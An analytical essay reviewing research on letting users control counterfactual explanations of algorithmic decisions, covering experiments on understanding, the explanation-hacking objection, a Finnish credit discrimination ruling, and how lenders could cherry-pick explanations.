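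Such a result is good evidence that the Texas nodes affect the answer. It is weaker evidence that the graph's details are right, because researchers usually change whole groups at once and, in Ameisen and colleagues' experiments, report the range of layers with the largest effect. Across pairs of internal features, the influence shown in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching one off, but predictions became much less accurate many layers later. The test also cannot rule out a second route through the unpinned nodes. In Yavuz's riddles, two non-overlapping sets of neurons could each produce the same change, so an analyst who had pinned only one set would still have seen the intervention succeed.

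## Whether control improves understanding and decisions

Control over explanations could help people in three ways. They may use the controls and enjoy using them, they may understand the model well enough to predict its decisions, or they may get a better result, such as a loan they can afford. Researchers often treat evidence of one of these benefits as evidence of the others.

Our loan applicant could have one of these without the others. If she fixes her income at 2, asks for a loan of at least 4 and caps her savings at 7, a tool can give her a plan to save 6 and borrow 4. She gets her car, but because she fixed her income, she never learns that it counts four times as much as savings. Another applicant might spend an hour moving sliders, work out the lender's whole rule and discover that no plan within his means would succeed.

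Most of the evidence from GAM Coach and the 2024 comparison of limits and weights is about which settings people changed and how satisfied they were. The experiments on ranges did test understanding, but their participants had no settings to adjust.

### More control usually brings more information

Suppose a researcher sends one group of applicants a letter with a single counterfactual, savings of 8. A second group gets a tool with sliders, and each person tries fifteen combinations. If the second group does better on a test about the lender's rule, the sliders may not be the reason. Those people saw fifteen more decisions, and a printed list of the same fifteen might have taught them just as much.

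A researcher could separate the two explanations by pairing people up, so that one works the sliders while the other only watches the results. Because both would see the same decisions, a difference in their scores would be much better evidence that control itself has an effect.

Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, argue that many comparisons of interactive and static explanations give the interactive group extra information. The clearest success they cite is a 2019 experiment on university admissions. Participants who could change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed answered about two more of twelve test questions correctly than those who could not. But the interactive group could get a decision for any applicant they invented, while the static group saw a fixed set of applicants. The interactive group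 also spent almost five minutes longer on the task.

Other experiments were less encouraging. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) reports large randomised experiments on three prediction tasks. Interactive explanations made people rate the AI's help as more useful, but they improved performance only a little and may have reinforced people's biases. Here too, people with interactive explanations had more information as well as more control, because they could edit the model's inputs, which makes the small gain more disappointing.

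Kölmel and colleagues describe an insurance experiment by Bove and colleagues (2022) in which the interactive features only ranked and displayed the relevant factors. People were more satisfied with the interactive version than with a static one, but their understanding was no better. It is unclear from this description whether both versions contained the same facts.

Extra information can improve understanding even in experiments that don't test control. Kölmel and colleagues also cite a loan experiment by Bove and colleagues (2023) that deliberately gave some people more information than others. People who explored several counterfactuals understood the model better than people who explored one, both on a test and by their own account. An interactive tool that generates many counterfactuals could therefore succeed because of the extra information rather than the control.

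They also mention a positive result from Holzinger and colleagues (2019), who let people steer an optimisation algorithm directly in a game and found that the combined performance of person and algorithm improved. But those people were helping to find a solution, not choosing an explanation of one, so we would learn little about explanations by comparing how much information each group had.

### Giving the sliders to the user, to the system or to nobody

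Kölmel and colleagues designed their own experiment to remove the difference in information. Their interface offered ten cases that a model had classified the same way. Users could pick any case and press a button to get ten counterfactuals, as often as they liked. Each feature had a slider that made it more or less likely to change, with one setting that locked it.

The interface had three versions. In the fixed version, every slider stayed in the neutral position. In the system-randomised version, the software moved the sliders to random positions before each request and locked each feature 15% of the time. Users could see these settings but not change them. In the user-controlled version, users set the sliders themselves.

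The features were labelled only A to E, so participants could not rely on what they already believed about loans or medicine. The researchers created the data so that A, B and C influenced the outcome, while D and E were related to each other but had no effect on it. They trained a random forest to predict the outcome from these data.

The 64 participants were students of technical or engineering subjects, mostly in their early twenties. Each used one version for 30 minutes and then took a test. They had to say which features influenced the outcome, predict the outcome for three new cases and, for two more, choose the change most likely to reverse it. The researchers expected the system-randomised version to work best, because it would give people varied explanations without the effort of operating the controls.

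| Average score | Fixed | System-randomised | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration (cases opened plus sets requested) | 62.55 | 98.62 | 124.14 |
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-reported understanding (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Confidence in answers about features (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| Satisfaction with explanations (1 to 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
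| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |

People with control explored about twice as much as people with the fixed version, but their objective understanding was no better. They rated their own understanding significantly lower than the fixed group rated theirs, and they were significantly more frustrated than either of the other groups. They also reported the highest mental demand, significantly above the fixed group's. Confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between versions.

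In this experiment, "equal information" means that everyone could request as many counterfactuals as they wanted, not that everyone saw the same number. The averages for exploration and the ratio of cases opened to sets requested suggest that people in the fixed group requested roughly 30 sets each and people in the other two groups more than 70. The user-controlled group therefore saw more than twice as many counterfactuals as the fixed group but did no better on the test.

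The fixed group's counterfactuals were probably also less varied, because the search always used the same weights. With the first lender's distance function, for example, the ten nearest plans for our loan applicant would all be close to savings of 8, so she could request plan after plan without learning that a raise would help. Random settings would sometimes lock savings and reveal the other remedies. The fairest comparison is therefore between the system-randomised and user-controlled groups, who could see the same kinds of counterfactuals and scored 7.67 and 7.43 respectively.

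With about 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of user control, compared with random settings, of about 1.3 points worse to 0.8 points better. In the admissions experiment, the gain was two extra correct answers out of twelve, equivalent to about 1.7 points on this test. An effect that large is hard to reconcile with these results, at least for a task this simple.

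### How far the null result reaches

The task may have been too easy for control to matter. Kölmel and colleagues note that all three groups scored well, and suspect that a model with so few features left little for the controls to reveal. Scores still had some room to improve, since no group averaged as much as 8 points. If the test gave one point for each of the five features judged correctly and one for each of the other five questions, the maximum would be 10 and guessing would earn about 4.7.

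The design of the sliders may have contributed to the frustration. The paper describes them in two incompatible ways. In one, lowering a slider makes a feature more likely to change, until the lowest setting prevents it from changing at all. If participants used this confusing version, a better design might be less frustrating.

The lower self-ratings also have more than one possible explanation. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that people in the fixed group suffered from an illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overestimate how well one understands a complicated system. But participants rated the statement "I understand how the application's algorithm works". For people with five sliders, the application included a search that responds to weights, so they had more to understand. They could know exactly which features mattered and still disagree with the statement because they did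 not understand the sliders.

People who controlled the sliders locked features in 33% of the available settings, compared with 14% under the random settings. Kölmel and colleagues think they were simplifying the task to cope with its complexity, but locking features could equally have been good experimental practice. A participant who locks A, B and C and gets no counterfactual has found evidence that D and E don't affect the outcome. Click records don't show whether a user was methodical or overwhelmed, and the researchers acknowledge that asking people to think aloud would have helped.

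People given random settings also took unexpectedly long, spending 114 seconds on each case, compared with 65 in the fixed group and 52 in the user-controlled group. They may have been looking for a reason behind settings that had none. If so, the study's design accidentally added to their time, though they also reported the least frustration.

A more basic limit is that the participants had no personal reason to lock anything. Our applicant locks her income because her salary is fixed and she wants a plan that doesn't require changing it, but no participant had a fixed value of A or needed B to stay above 4. The experiment is good evidence that giving people the controls doesn't by itself teach them how a simple model works, but it didn't test whether the controls help people find an explanation they can use.

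### Filtering an explanation or generating a new one

Some controls require less of the user than sliders that change the search. In the master's thesis *How Do You Take Your Ice Cream?*, Panigrahi (2025) studied explanations of a model that identifies birds in photographs. Twenty-four participants with varying knowledge of birds and of machine learning tried mock-ups of three common types of explanation: heatmaps over the photograph, lists of concepts such as "yellow crown", and image regions matched to similar regions in other photographs.

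Each type came in a static version and three interactive ones. A filter let people hide the less important parts of the explanation with a slider. An overlay showed a label or location when they pointed at something. Six menus let them edit the bird, such as by giving it a striped back, and see how the prediction and explanation changed.

Twelve participants said that filtering made the explanations less overwhelming, while twelve described the editing menus as overwhelming. The six menus had two options each, giving 64 possible birds, and people struggled to work out which edit had caused which change. In 61 of 72 trials with the menus, participants coped by making one edit at a time and reversing it before trying another. Still, 20 of the 24 found editing useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general.

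These are impressions from interviews, and the ratings do not confirm a gain in understanding. Participants found it about equally hard in all four versions to understand why the model had produced an explanation, with no significant differences. The versions also differed in the information they showed, as Panigrahi acknowledges. The filtered heatmap lacked the static version's colour gradient, and editing the bird produced predictions that the static version never showed. Participants rated filtering as giving them more information than the static version, although filtering was meant to let them hide some.

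The contrast between filtering and editing may explain the frustration in Kölmel and colleagues' experiment. A filter leaves the explanation unchanged, so the user can see exactly what the filter does. Sliders that alter the search, like menus that alter the bird, produce a new explanation each time, and the user has to work out what changed and why. Our applicant might find it easier to start from a stored collection of plans and hide the ones she can't use, which is roughly how FACET handles her conditions.

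Both studies recommend giving people more guidance, but neither tested its suggestion. Panigrahi suggests preventing people from making several edits at once, and Kölmel and colleagues suggest short notes explaining what a given adjustment would help to test.

### Better suggestions from the same limits

Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, compared two counterfactual methods that let the user set limits. In one, their own user feedback-based counterfactual explanation (UFCE), the user says which features may change and within what ranges. UFCE searches those ranges for nearby cases with the desired decision, changing one feature, then two, then three. If our applicant were willing to raise her savings as high as 7 and cut her loan as low as 4, neither change alone would be enough, since the scores would be 9 and 7. Changing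 both would produce a plan such as savings of 7 with a loan of 5.

The other method was DiCE, an established search method that State and colleagues also used for comparison. It accepts the same kinds of limits but looks for counterfactuals that are close to the original case and also differ from one another.

Participants played a game in which they fed an imaginary creature leaves from five plants, on a limited budget. Only three of the plants affected its health. Players using UFCE or DiCE first set ranges for the leaves, and after a failed attempt they could press a help button for a suggestion. A control group played without suggestions. The researchers analysed data from 70 of the 101 participants: 20 who used UFCE, 26 who used DiCE and 24 in the control group.

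Both groups that received suggestions were better than the control group at identifying which plants mattered, with no significant difference between the UFCE and DiCE groups (adjusted p = 1). In the game, however, UFCE users scored significantly higher than DiCE users (p = 0.022), who scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.037). UFCE users thus got better results than DiCE users without a detectable advantage in understanding, which is possible because people can reach their goal by following a good suggestion without knowing why it works.

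The comparison with the control group doesn't isolate the effect of user control, because the suggestions gave players information that the control group never received. UFCE and DiCE users had similar controls and similar access to help, so UFCE's advantage presumably came from the content of its suggestions. Every player who received counterfactuals also supplied ranges, so the study can't show that counterfactuals with user feedback outperform those without it, although Kölmel and colleagues cite it as evidence that they do.

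Suffian and colleagues also conclude that UFCE improved satisfaction and trust. Apart from the questions about plants, the survey compared the two methods on 16 items. Four differed significantly, with UFCE users more likely to say that they had learned from the suggestions, had used them, had confidence in them and felt safe relying on them. The smallest of the four p-values was 0.009, so none would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 16 comparisons, which requires a value below about 0.003. Trust in the system's predictions was about the same in all three groups.

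### When the best plan depends on a timetable

The game had no circumstances that only the player knew about. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) included such circumstances in its task and measured how good people's plans were.

Participants played career counsellors for students whose internship applications an algorithm had rejected. Each student had between zero and five stars in each of four skills, and each course added one star in one skill. The counsellor could choose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable. A good plan had to get the student accepted and finish as early as possible, because the student was struggling to pay rent. Counsellors earned a small bonus for each successful plan, and a larger one for a faster plan.

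The algorithm's data included the skills but not the timetable. For each student in the first experiment, seven combinations of courses would have led to acceptance. With an aligned timetable, students could complete any of the seven in two semesters. With a misaligned timetable, the combination in the counterfactual took three semesters, and only one of the other six took two.

Upadhyay and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation. A counterfactual showed one set of star ratings that the algorithm would have accepted. Reason codes listed the three most important skills in order, without numbers, much like the principal reasons that US lenders give. Feature attributions used bars to show how much each skill counted. The fourth kind, used in the last experiment, showed two counterfactuals side by side. Each experiment compared two explanations, and every participant used both.

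| Explanations compared | People analysed | Plans accepted | Semesters needed, misaligned timetable | Share who preferred each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual / reason codes | 100 | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.90 / 2.47 | 74% / 26% |
| Feature attributions / reason codes | 100 | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.62 / 2.52 | 76% / 24% |
| Two counterfactuals / reason codes | 102 | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.95 / 2.36 | 75% / 25% |

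Accepted plans took either two or three semesters, so an average of 2.90 means that only about one in ten took two. With reason codes, about half did. This effect is large (|r| = 0.61, where 0.5 usually counts as large). It was larger in the third experiment (0.75) and small in the second (0.27). When the timetable was aligned, a single counterfactual led to slightly faster plans than reason codes did, averaging 2.00 semesters against 2.08.

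The written comments suggest why. Most people who saw a counterfactual simply followed it, while those who saw reason codes mentioned time more often, and many of them turned to the second most important skill when the most important one came too late in the timetable. Feature attributions contained more information than reason codes but led to slightly slower plans, possibly because people who saw a long bar for one skill waited for its courses. In each experiment, about three-quarters of participants preferred the explanation that had led to slower plans under the misaligned timetable.

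All three experiments varied the amount of information by design, and more information did not reliably produce better plans. The third experiment also involves a trade-off between how likely a plan is to be accepted and how soon the student finishes. With two counterfactuals, 88.1% of plans were accepted, compared with 72.3% with reason codes, a large improvement (r = 0.51). The semester figures exclude plans that failed. A student who can wait would prefer the more certain plan, and only one who might lose her home before the third semester should accept a higher risk of rejection to finish sooner.

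Our loan applicant has a similar problem. A letter recommending savings of 8 gives her a plan that is certain to work. But if she needs the car within two months and can't save that fast, she can't learn from the letter that a smaller loan would help. A list of reasons would show her what else she could change, but not by how much. She might save 5, ask to borrow 4 and be refused again with a score of 9.

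### Could stating the timetable have helped?

The explanation method produced slow plans because it lacked a fact that participants had. If they could have entered that fact, the method might have returned the fast plan. For example, if the university teaches the most important skill once in the second semester and once in the third, a student who wants to finish in two semesters can gain at most one star in it. Given this and similar hard limits for the other skills, a complete search would find the one combination that works in time and provide the certainty that reason codes lack.

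Upadhyay and colleagues did not test whether control helps, because none of their explanations accepted user input. They name GAM Coach as a promising candidate for future experiments. Such a tool could fail in ways their results can't rule out. Users would have to realise that the timetable matters, work out what it implies for each skill and enter the limits correctly. Those who see the task as following instructions may never use the controls.

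The third experiment offers some evidence on each side. In one set of tasks, only one of the two counterfactuals fitted into two semesters, and most people chose it. Their plans took 2.13 semesters on average, compared with 2.34 for reason codes. People can evidently recognise a suitable plan, which is encouraging for tools that let them compare options. When neither counterfactual fitted, they nearly always followed a slow one, averaging 2.95 semesters, and some commented that they had no choice, although one fast plan existed. A tool that accepts limits would be most valuable in this situation, but people who believe they have no alternative may not think to ask for one.

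Upadhyay and colleagues also used only explanations that did not reveal the full decision rule, because companies worry about applicants gaming the system. An interactive tool that answers unlimited requests reveals much more about the rule. A fair comparison with reason codes would have to limit the number of requests or accept that the company discloses more.

Upadhyay and colleagues show that counterfactuals can mislead people, but not how often this happens in practice. They argue that their negative result matters beyond the laboratory because real applicants have many more circumstances that an algorithm's data omit. That is plausible, but the researchers designed the misaligned timetable to make the recommended plan slow, so its effect is not an estimate of how much harm ordinary applicants suffer. The algorithm was also simple, giving each skill the same weight for every student.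 A short ranking may be a poorer guide where a skill's importance varies from person to person.

### Decisions that belonged to someone else

None of these experiments studied people dealing with their own real decisions. The counsellors knew their students only from the instructions, and Kölmel and colleagues' participants had no decision to make. Participants in the studies of GAM Coach and of limits and weights played the role of applicants. Choudhury and colleagues came closer by asking people which changes they would make themselves, but the loan refusals were imaginary.

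When a study uses invented situations, researchers know the right answer and can give everyone the same problem, but participants lack the private knowledge that users are meant to express by setting limits and weights. For example, a participant who reads that a student is short of money knows no more about that student than the researcher does.

Controls could work better or worse when the stakes are real. An applicant who needs a car to get to work has good reason to persist with a difficult tool, and she doesn't have to imagine whether a raise is possible. But she may also be anxious or short of time, and the extra mental effort could then make her give up and accept the default plan. To find out, researchers would have to follow applicants from the refusal to the next application and record whether they carried out the plan they had chosen.

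## Whether an explanation the user selected still explains the decision

Suppose the lender's rule also deducts 5 points from anyone who lives in a certain postcode. A man who lives there applies with income 2.5, savings 6 and a requested loan of 6. His finances score 10 + 6 − 6 = 10, which would be enough, but the deduction leaves him with 5 and the lender refuses him. Someone with identical finances who lives just outside the postcode gets the loan.

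The applicant can't afford to move, so he locks his postcode in the lender's explanation tool. The tool then suggests changing his income to 3.75, his savings to 11 or his loan to 1. Any one of these changes would get him approved, and none involves his postcode.

This is an objection to the whole idea of letting people choose their explanations:

1. An explanation of a decision should show why it was made.
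2. A user's limits and weights select for what is useful or welcome.
3. The reason that mattered may be neither.

An explanation the user selected can therefore be valid and still fail to show the reason for the decision. The validity test doesn't detect this, because it only checks whether the changed instance would get approval.

### Which reason mattered

The first premise is hard to apply because four different single changes would reverse this refusal, and a new postcode is only one of them. Whether the postcode is *the* reason depends on what the applicant is compared with. The table shows how many points each feature adds or takes away, using the earlier average for people who only just pass (income 3, savings 4, loan 6) and assuming that none of them live in the penalised postcode.

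| Compared with | Income | Savings | Loan | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for every feature | +10 | +6 | −6 | −5 |
| People who only just pass | −2 | +2 | 0 | −5 |

The loan hurt him most in the first comparison, and the postcode hurt him most in the second. The second comparison is more relevant to a complaint of unfair treatment because it shows where he differs from people the lender accepts. But that is a judgement about the explanation's purpose, and it can't be derived from the model.

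The second premise is only partly true, since people can also use limits to investigate. If he locked his income, savings and loan and left the postcode free, the tool would return a different postcode immediately. But he would already have to suspect the postcode, and the lender would have to include it among the controls. A system that gives users no choice and returns one nearest counterfactual may also leave out the postcode, if its designers ruled out a change of address or penalised it heavily.

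User control can mislead people who use it honestly. When they lock a feature because they can't change it, the tool also treats the lock as a sign that they don't want to know whether that feature counted against them.

### Why features that nobody can change still matter

A real Finnish case shows what such a lock could hide. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes how the company Svea Ekonomi refused a man in his thirties credit for building materials in 2015. He had no record of payment defaults, and the company did not look at his income. His score depended on his age, gender, mother tongue and place of residence. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers.

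The company first told the applicant that it didn't have to justify its decision, then said the decision was based on a statistical credit rating. An ombudsman investigated for more than a year. In 2018 a tribunal ruled that the company had discriminated and banned the practice under threat of a conditional fine of €100,000. The tribunal found it remarkable that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

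Those two counterfactuals are worthless as recourse, but they were central to his case. A tool that sensibly locked age, gender and mother tongue would have left him only his address to change, so at best it would have suggested moving to a town.

A postcode is less obviously objectionable than gender, but it can stand in for legally protected characteristics. Consumer Reports (2021) found that when US car insurers set prices using factors such as education, job status and zip code, consumers of colour paid more than their risk could explain. One applicant's counterfactual can't reveal a pattern like that. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes a method, *PreCoF*, that looks for such patterns by comparing which features change in the counterfactuals of different groups. A counterfactual that changes only the sensitive feature points to direct discrimination. To find indirect discrimination,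 the method trains the model without that feature and checks whether other features play a different role for each group. Both comparisons need unfiltered counterfactuals. If every applicant in the penalised area locks the postcode, it disappears from the group comparison as well as from their own explanations.

A model's reasons need checking even when its approval rates are equal across groups. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) found that models satisfying standard measures of equal outcomes on credit, income and mortgage data could still rely on substantially different reasoning for people in different groups.

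### Explanation hacking

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's *Explanation Hacking* (2024) contains the most developed version of the objection. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 65-year-old mainly because of age. One true counterfactual is that the applicant would have got the loan if they had been five to ten years younger. Another is that they would have got it with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income a year, which offers the applicant recourse but hides that age was the main reason.

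They think this also shifts responsibility. Suppose a fire spreads through a block of flats because the developer ignored the safety regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that it would not have spread if they had lined their walls with fountains instead of books and furniture. An explanation that lists only what the tenants could have done makes the fire seem like their responsibility.

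Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's term "explanation hacking" comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that gives a significant result. One decision has so many valid counterfactuals that whoever filters them can find one to suit almost any purpose. They recommend that designers register their assumptions in advance and keep to them, even when users dislike the result. They name ViCE and DECE, the two early tools with locks, as examples of the live model exploration they want designers to move away from.

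The comparison with p-hacking goes too far in one respect, because a p-hacked finding is often false, while a counterfactual remains true however many others someone discarded. The mistake is to infer "this is why they refused me" from "this is what the tool showed me". Someone who asked for a plan and knows that she got one has not been misled. The comparison fits a lender better, because a lender can look through the results and pick one for somebody else to read.

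Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that understanding should come before recourse, and that people should always receive an explanation of the core reasons. They don't provide a method for finding those reasons, but one of their suggestions is to keep the features that recur across many people's counterfactuals. This could fail badly in the loan example. If only 2% of applicants live in the penalised postcode, the postcode will rarely appear in the counterfactuals, and the filter would remove it from the explanations given to the people it affects.

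### The case for a workable plan

The obvious reply is that someone who has just been denied a loan mainly needs a way to get one. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh attribute a version of this reply to the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian and the philosopher Mark Alfano, who argue that people make plans that depend on one another, so they need to know reliably what would change a decision. Recourse gives them that knowledge, and with it some power over institutions whose decisions they would otherwise have to accept.

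Sullivan and Kasirzadeh answer that knowing which options are closed also helps people plan. The postcode case supports them, since the reason for the refusal would help the man decide what to do. If he doesn't know about the postcode penalty, he might spend two years saving another $5,000 to offset it, when he could have challenged it or gone to a lender that doesn't apply it.

The reply is much stronger for the woman from the earlier examples, who has no postcode penalty. She is five points short because of her finances alone, so learning which feature counts as the "core" one would do little for her. She needs the plan to save 6 and borrow 4. So which explanation should come first depends on whether the decision rests on something objectionable, which an applicant can't know before seeing the reasons.

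### Showing both

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that people can have both an explanation and a recommendation, as long as the lender doesn't call the recommendation an explanation. A tool could provide both by running two searches. One would stay within the user's limits and return a plan. The other would let locked features such as postcode and age change, hold everything else fixed, and report whether the decision changes. The applicant would read that savings of 11 would get him approved, and also that he would have got the loan at a different address.

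A simple yes-or-no check would miss many people. If the woman with income 2, savings 3 and a loan of 6 lived in the penalised postcode, she would score 0. Changing only her address would raise her score to 5, which is still a refusal, so the check would find nothing even though the penalty has doubled her shortfall. A better report would compare the plans for the two addresses. She needs savings of 13 where she lives and 8 elsewhere, so she needs $5,000 more in savings because of her address.

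The second search finds only features that the model uses directly, so it would miss a lender that replaced the postcode with a close substitute. The result can also be hard to interpret when the feature is race or gender. Switching a person's race in the database is enough to show whether the model used that entry, but Sullivan and Kasirzadeh point out that a claim about what would have happened to the same person with a different race depends on contested assumptions about what race is.

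US lenders already have to provide something like the second half of this. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, forbids a lender that uses credit scoring from leaving any principal reason for a refusal out of the notice. A plan the applicant chose could not replace that notice. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted, so it could write only "place of residence". The man would learn that his address mattered, but not that it alone kept him from getting the loan.

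Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue for their proposal but did not test it on users. People who find one explanation demanding may skip the second, especially if it describes something they can't change.

### How a provider could steer the choice

Users choose only from what the provider built. The lender decides which features get a control, which locks are on by default and what the starting weights are. Suppose a change of 1 in income, 5 in savings or 5 in the loan adds 1 to a plan's score, and plans with lower scores appear first. The man's savings plan and loan plan then tie at 1. A lender that earns more from larger loans could set the default loan weight to 1.1, and "save more" would appear first for everyone in his position who kept the default weights.

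Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, list the ways a provider can influence an explanation without changing the model or saying anything false. The provider can switch methods, adjust a method's settings, or rerun a randomized method until it produces an explanation the provider prefers. They illustrate switching methods by applying ten counterfactual algorithms to one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm found no counterfactual. Only one of the other nine returned a counterfactual that changed the applicant's sex, and it also changed all 13 other features.

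The simplest method is to lock some features. DiCE accepts a list of features that may change, and Goethals and colleagues note that if the provider leaves sensitive features off the list, DiCE's counterfactuals will never reveal discrimination. They also describe motives other than hiding bias, such as giving unwanted groups advice that is harder to follow or recommending whatever earns the provider the most. These scenarios are hypothetical.

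Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether an auditor would notice cherry-picking. They call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best one under the rule the provider actually uses to rank explanations. A dishonest provider can announce a different rule afterwards. In one of their examples, two respectable rules select different explanations for why a woman on a temporary contract was refused a loan. Under "fewest changes", the best explanation is that she would have got the loan with a slightly higher income and a different gender. Under a standard measure of distance, the best explanation doesn't show the role of gender, and says instead that she would have got the loan with a permanent contract, a slightly higher income and one more year of age.

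In the experiments, the provider used DiCE on the Adult income data and secretly avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When it claimed to choose explanations by distance, an auditor with the full code could see that better ones existed. When it claimed to choose by fewest changes, the first ten cases showed no problem, but the auditor would have found eight among the first 100 where the provider had passed over a better explanation.

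Auditors with less access did worse. Hinns and colleagues varied the random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's chance choices, and compared runs that could change every feature with runs that could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 of 100 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average. Its explanations could look better than the unrestricted ones, and quality scores did not reliably show that anything was missing. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports a theoretical result that every explanation method meeting certain natural conditions will, in some cases, fail to distinguish a fair model from an unfair one. The survey adds that this limits what audits can guarantee, but that they are still useful.

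User control makes it even easier for a provider to defend leaving out an explanation. Under the definition that Hinns and colleagues use, a lender cherry-picks if it breaks its own rule by omitting the postcode explanation. But if its form asks "Can you change your postcode?" and its rule is to respect the answer, the lender follows the rule when it omits that explanation for an applicant who answers no. It can even show a regulator that applicants asked for the omission. Hinns and colleagues recommend that each sector agree on standard methods, ranking rules and seeds. For interactive tools, such a standard would also have to cover default locks and list the features that a lock may never hide.

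### What repeated questions give away

The applicants' best defence against steering is to ask more questions, and lenders have reasons to limit that. Suppose the man's tool shows him only whether a given combination would pass. He can find the required savings to within $10 in about ten tries by repeatedly halving the range, and he can do the same for income and the loan. If he knows that the rule is linear, about thirty tries give him the weights and the total he must reach, which is 15. A friend in another postcode who does the same gets a total of 10. By comparing totals, they can detect a penalty that neither tool shows, although they would still have to work out that the address caused it.

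By pooling their answers, the users have also copied most of the lender's model. Barocas and colleagues expect this risk to put firms off such tools. Pooling would be far less effective with a more complicated model. Hinns and colleagues judge that people who compare their explanations without knowing the model or the method could almost never prove cherry-picking.

The other worry is that people can game an explanation. When a lender recommends savings of 11, it assumes the man will save the money. He could instead borrow $5,000 from his sister, show the lender his balance and pay her back the next day. Barocas and colleagues treat this as one case of a general gap between features and the actions that change them. They argue that the remedy is to use features that help cause the outcome the lender cares about, but they do not measure how often people game explanations.

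The risk that applicants will game the system is a weak excuse for hiding the features most likely to reveal discrimination. Applicants can't change their age or mother tongue when a bank discloses that these affect its decisions. A postcode is easier to fake, for instance by giving a relative's address, but a lender can check it.

A regulator with access to the model can also get the answer without publishing anything. It can switch the postcode in every past application and count how many decisions change, whatever explanations the applicants chose. Lenders could run the same test on their own models. Eight years after the Svea Ekonomi ruling, Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, reported in its *Supervision release 8 April 2026* (2026) that some lenders had still not assessed whether the criteria in their scoring models comply with discrimination law.
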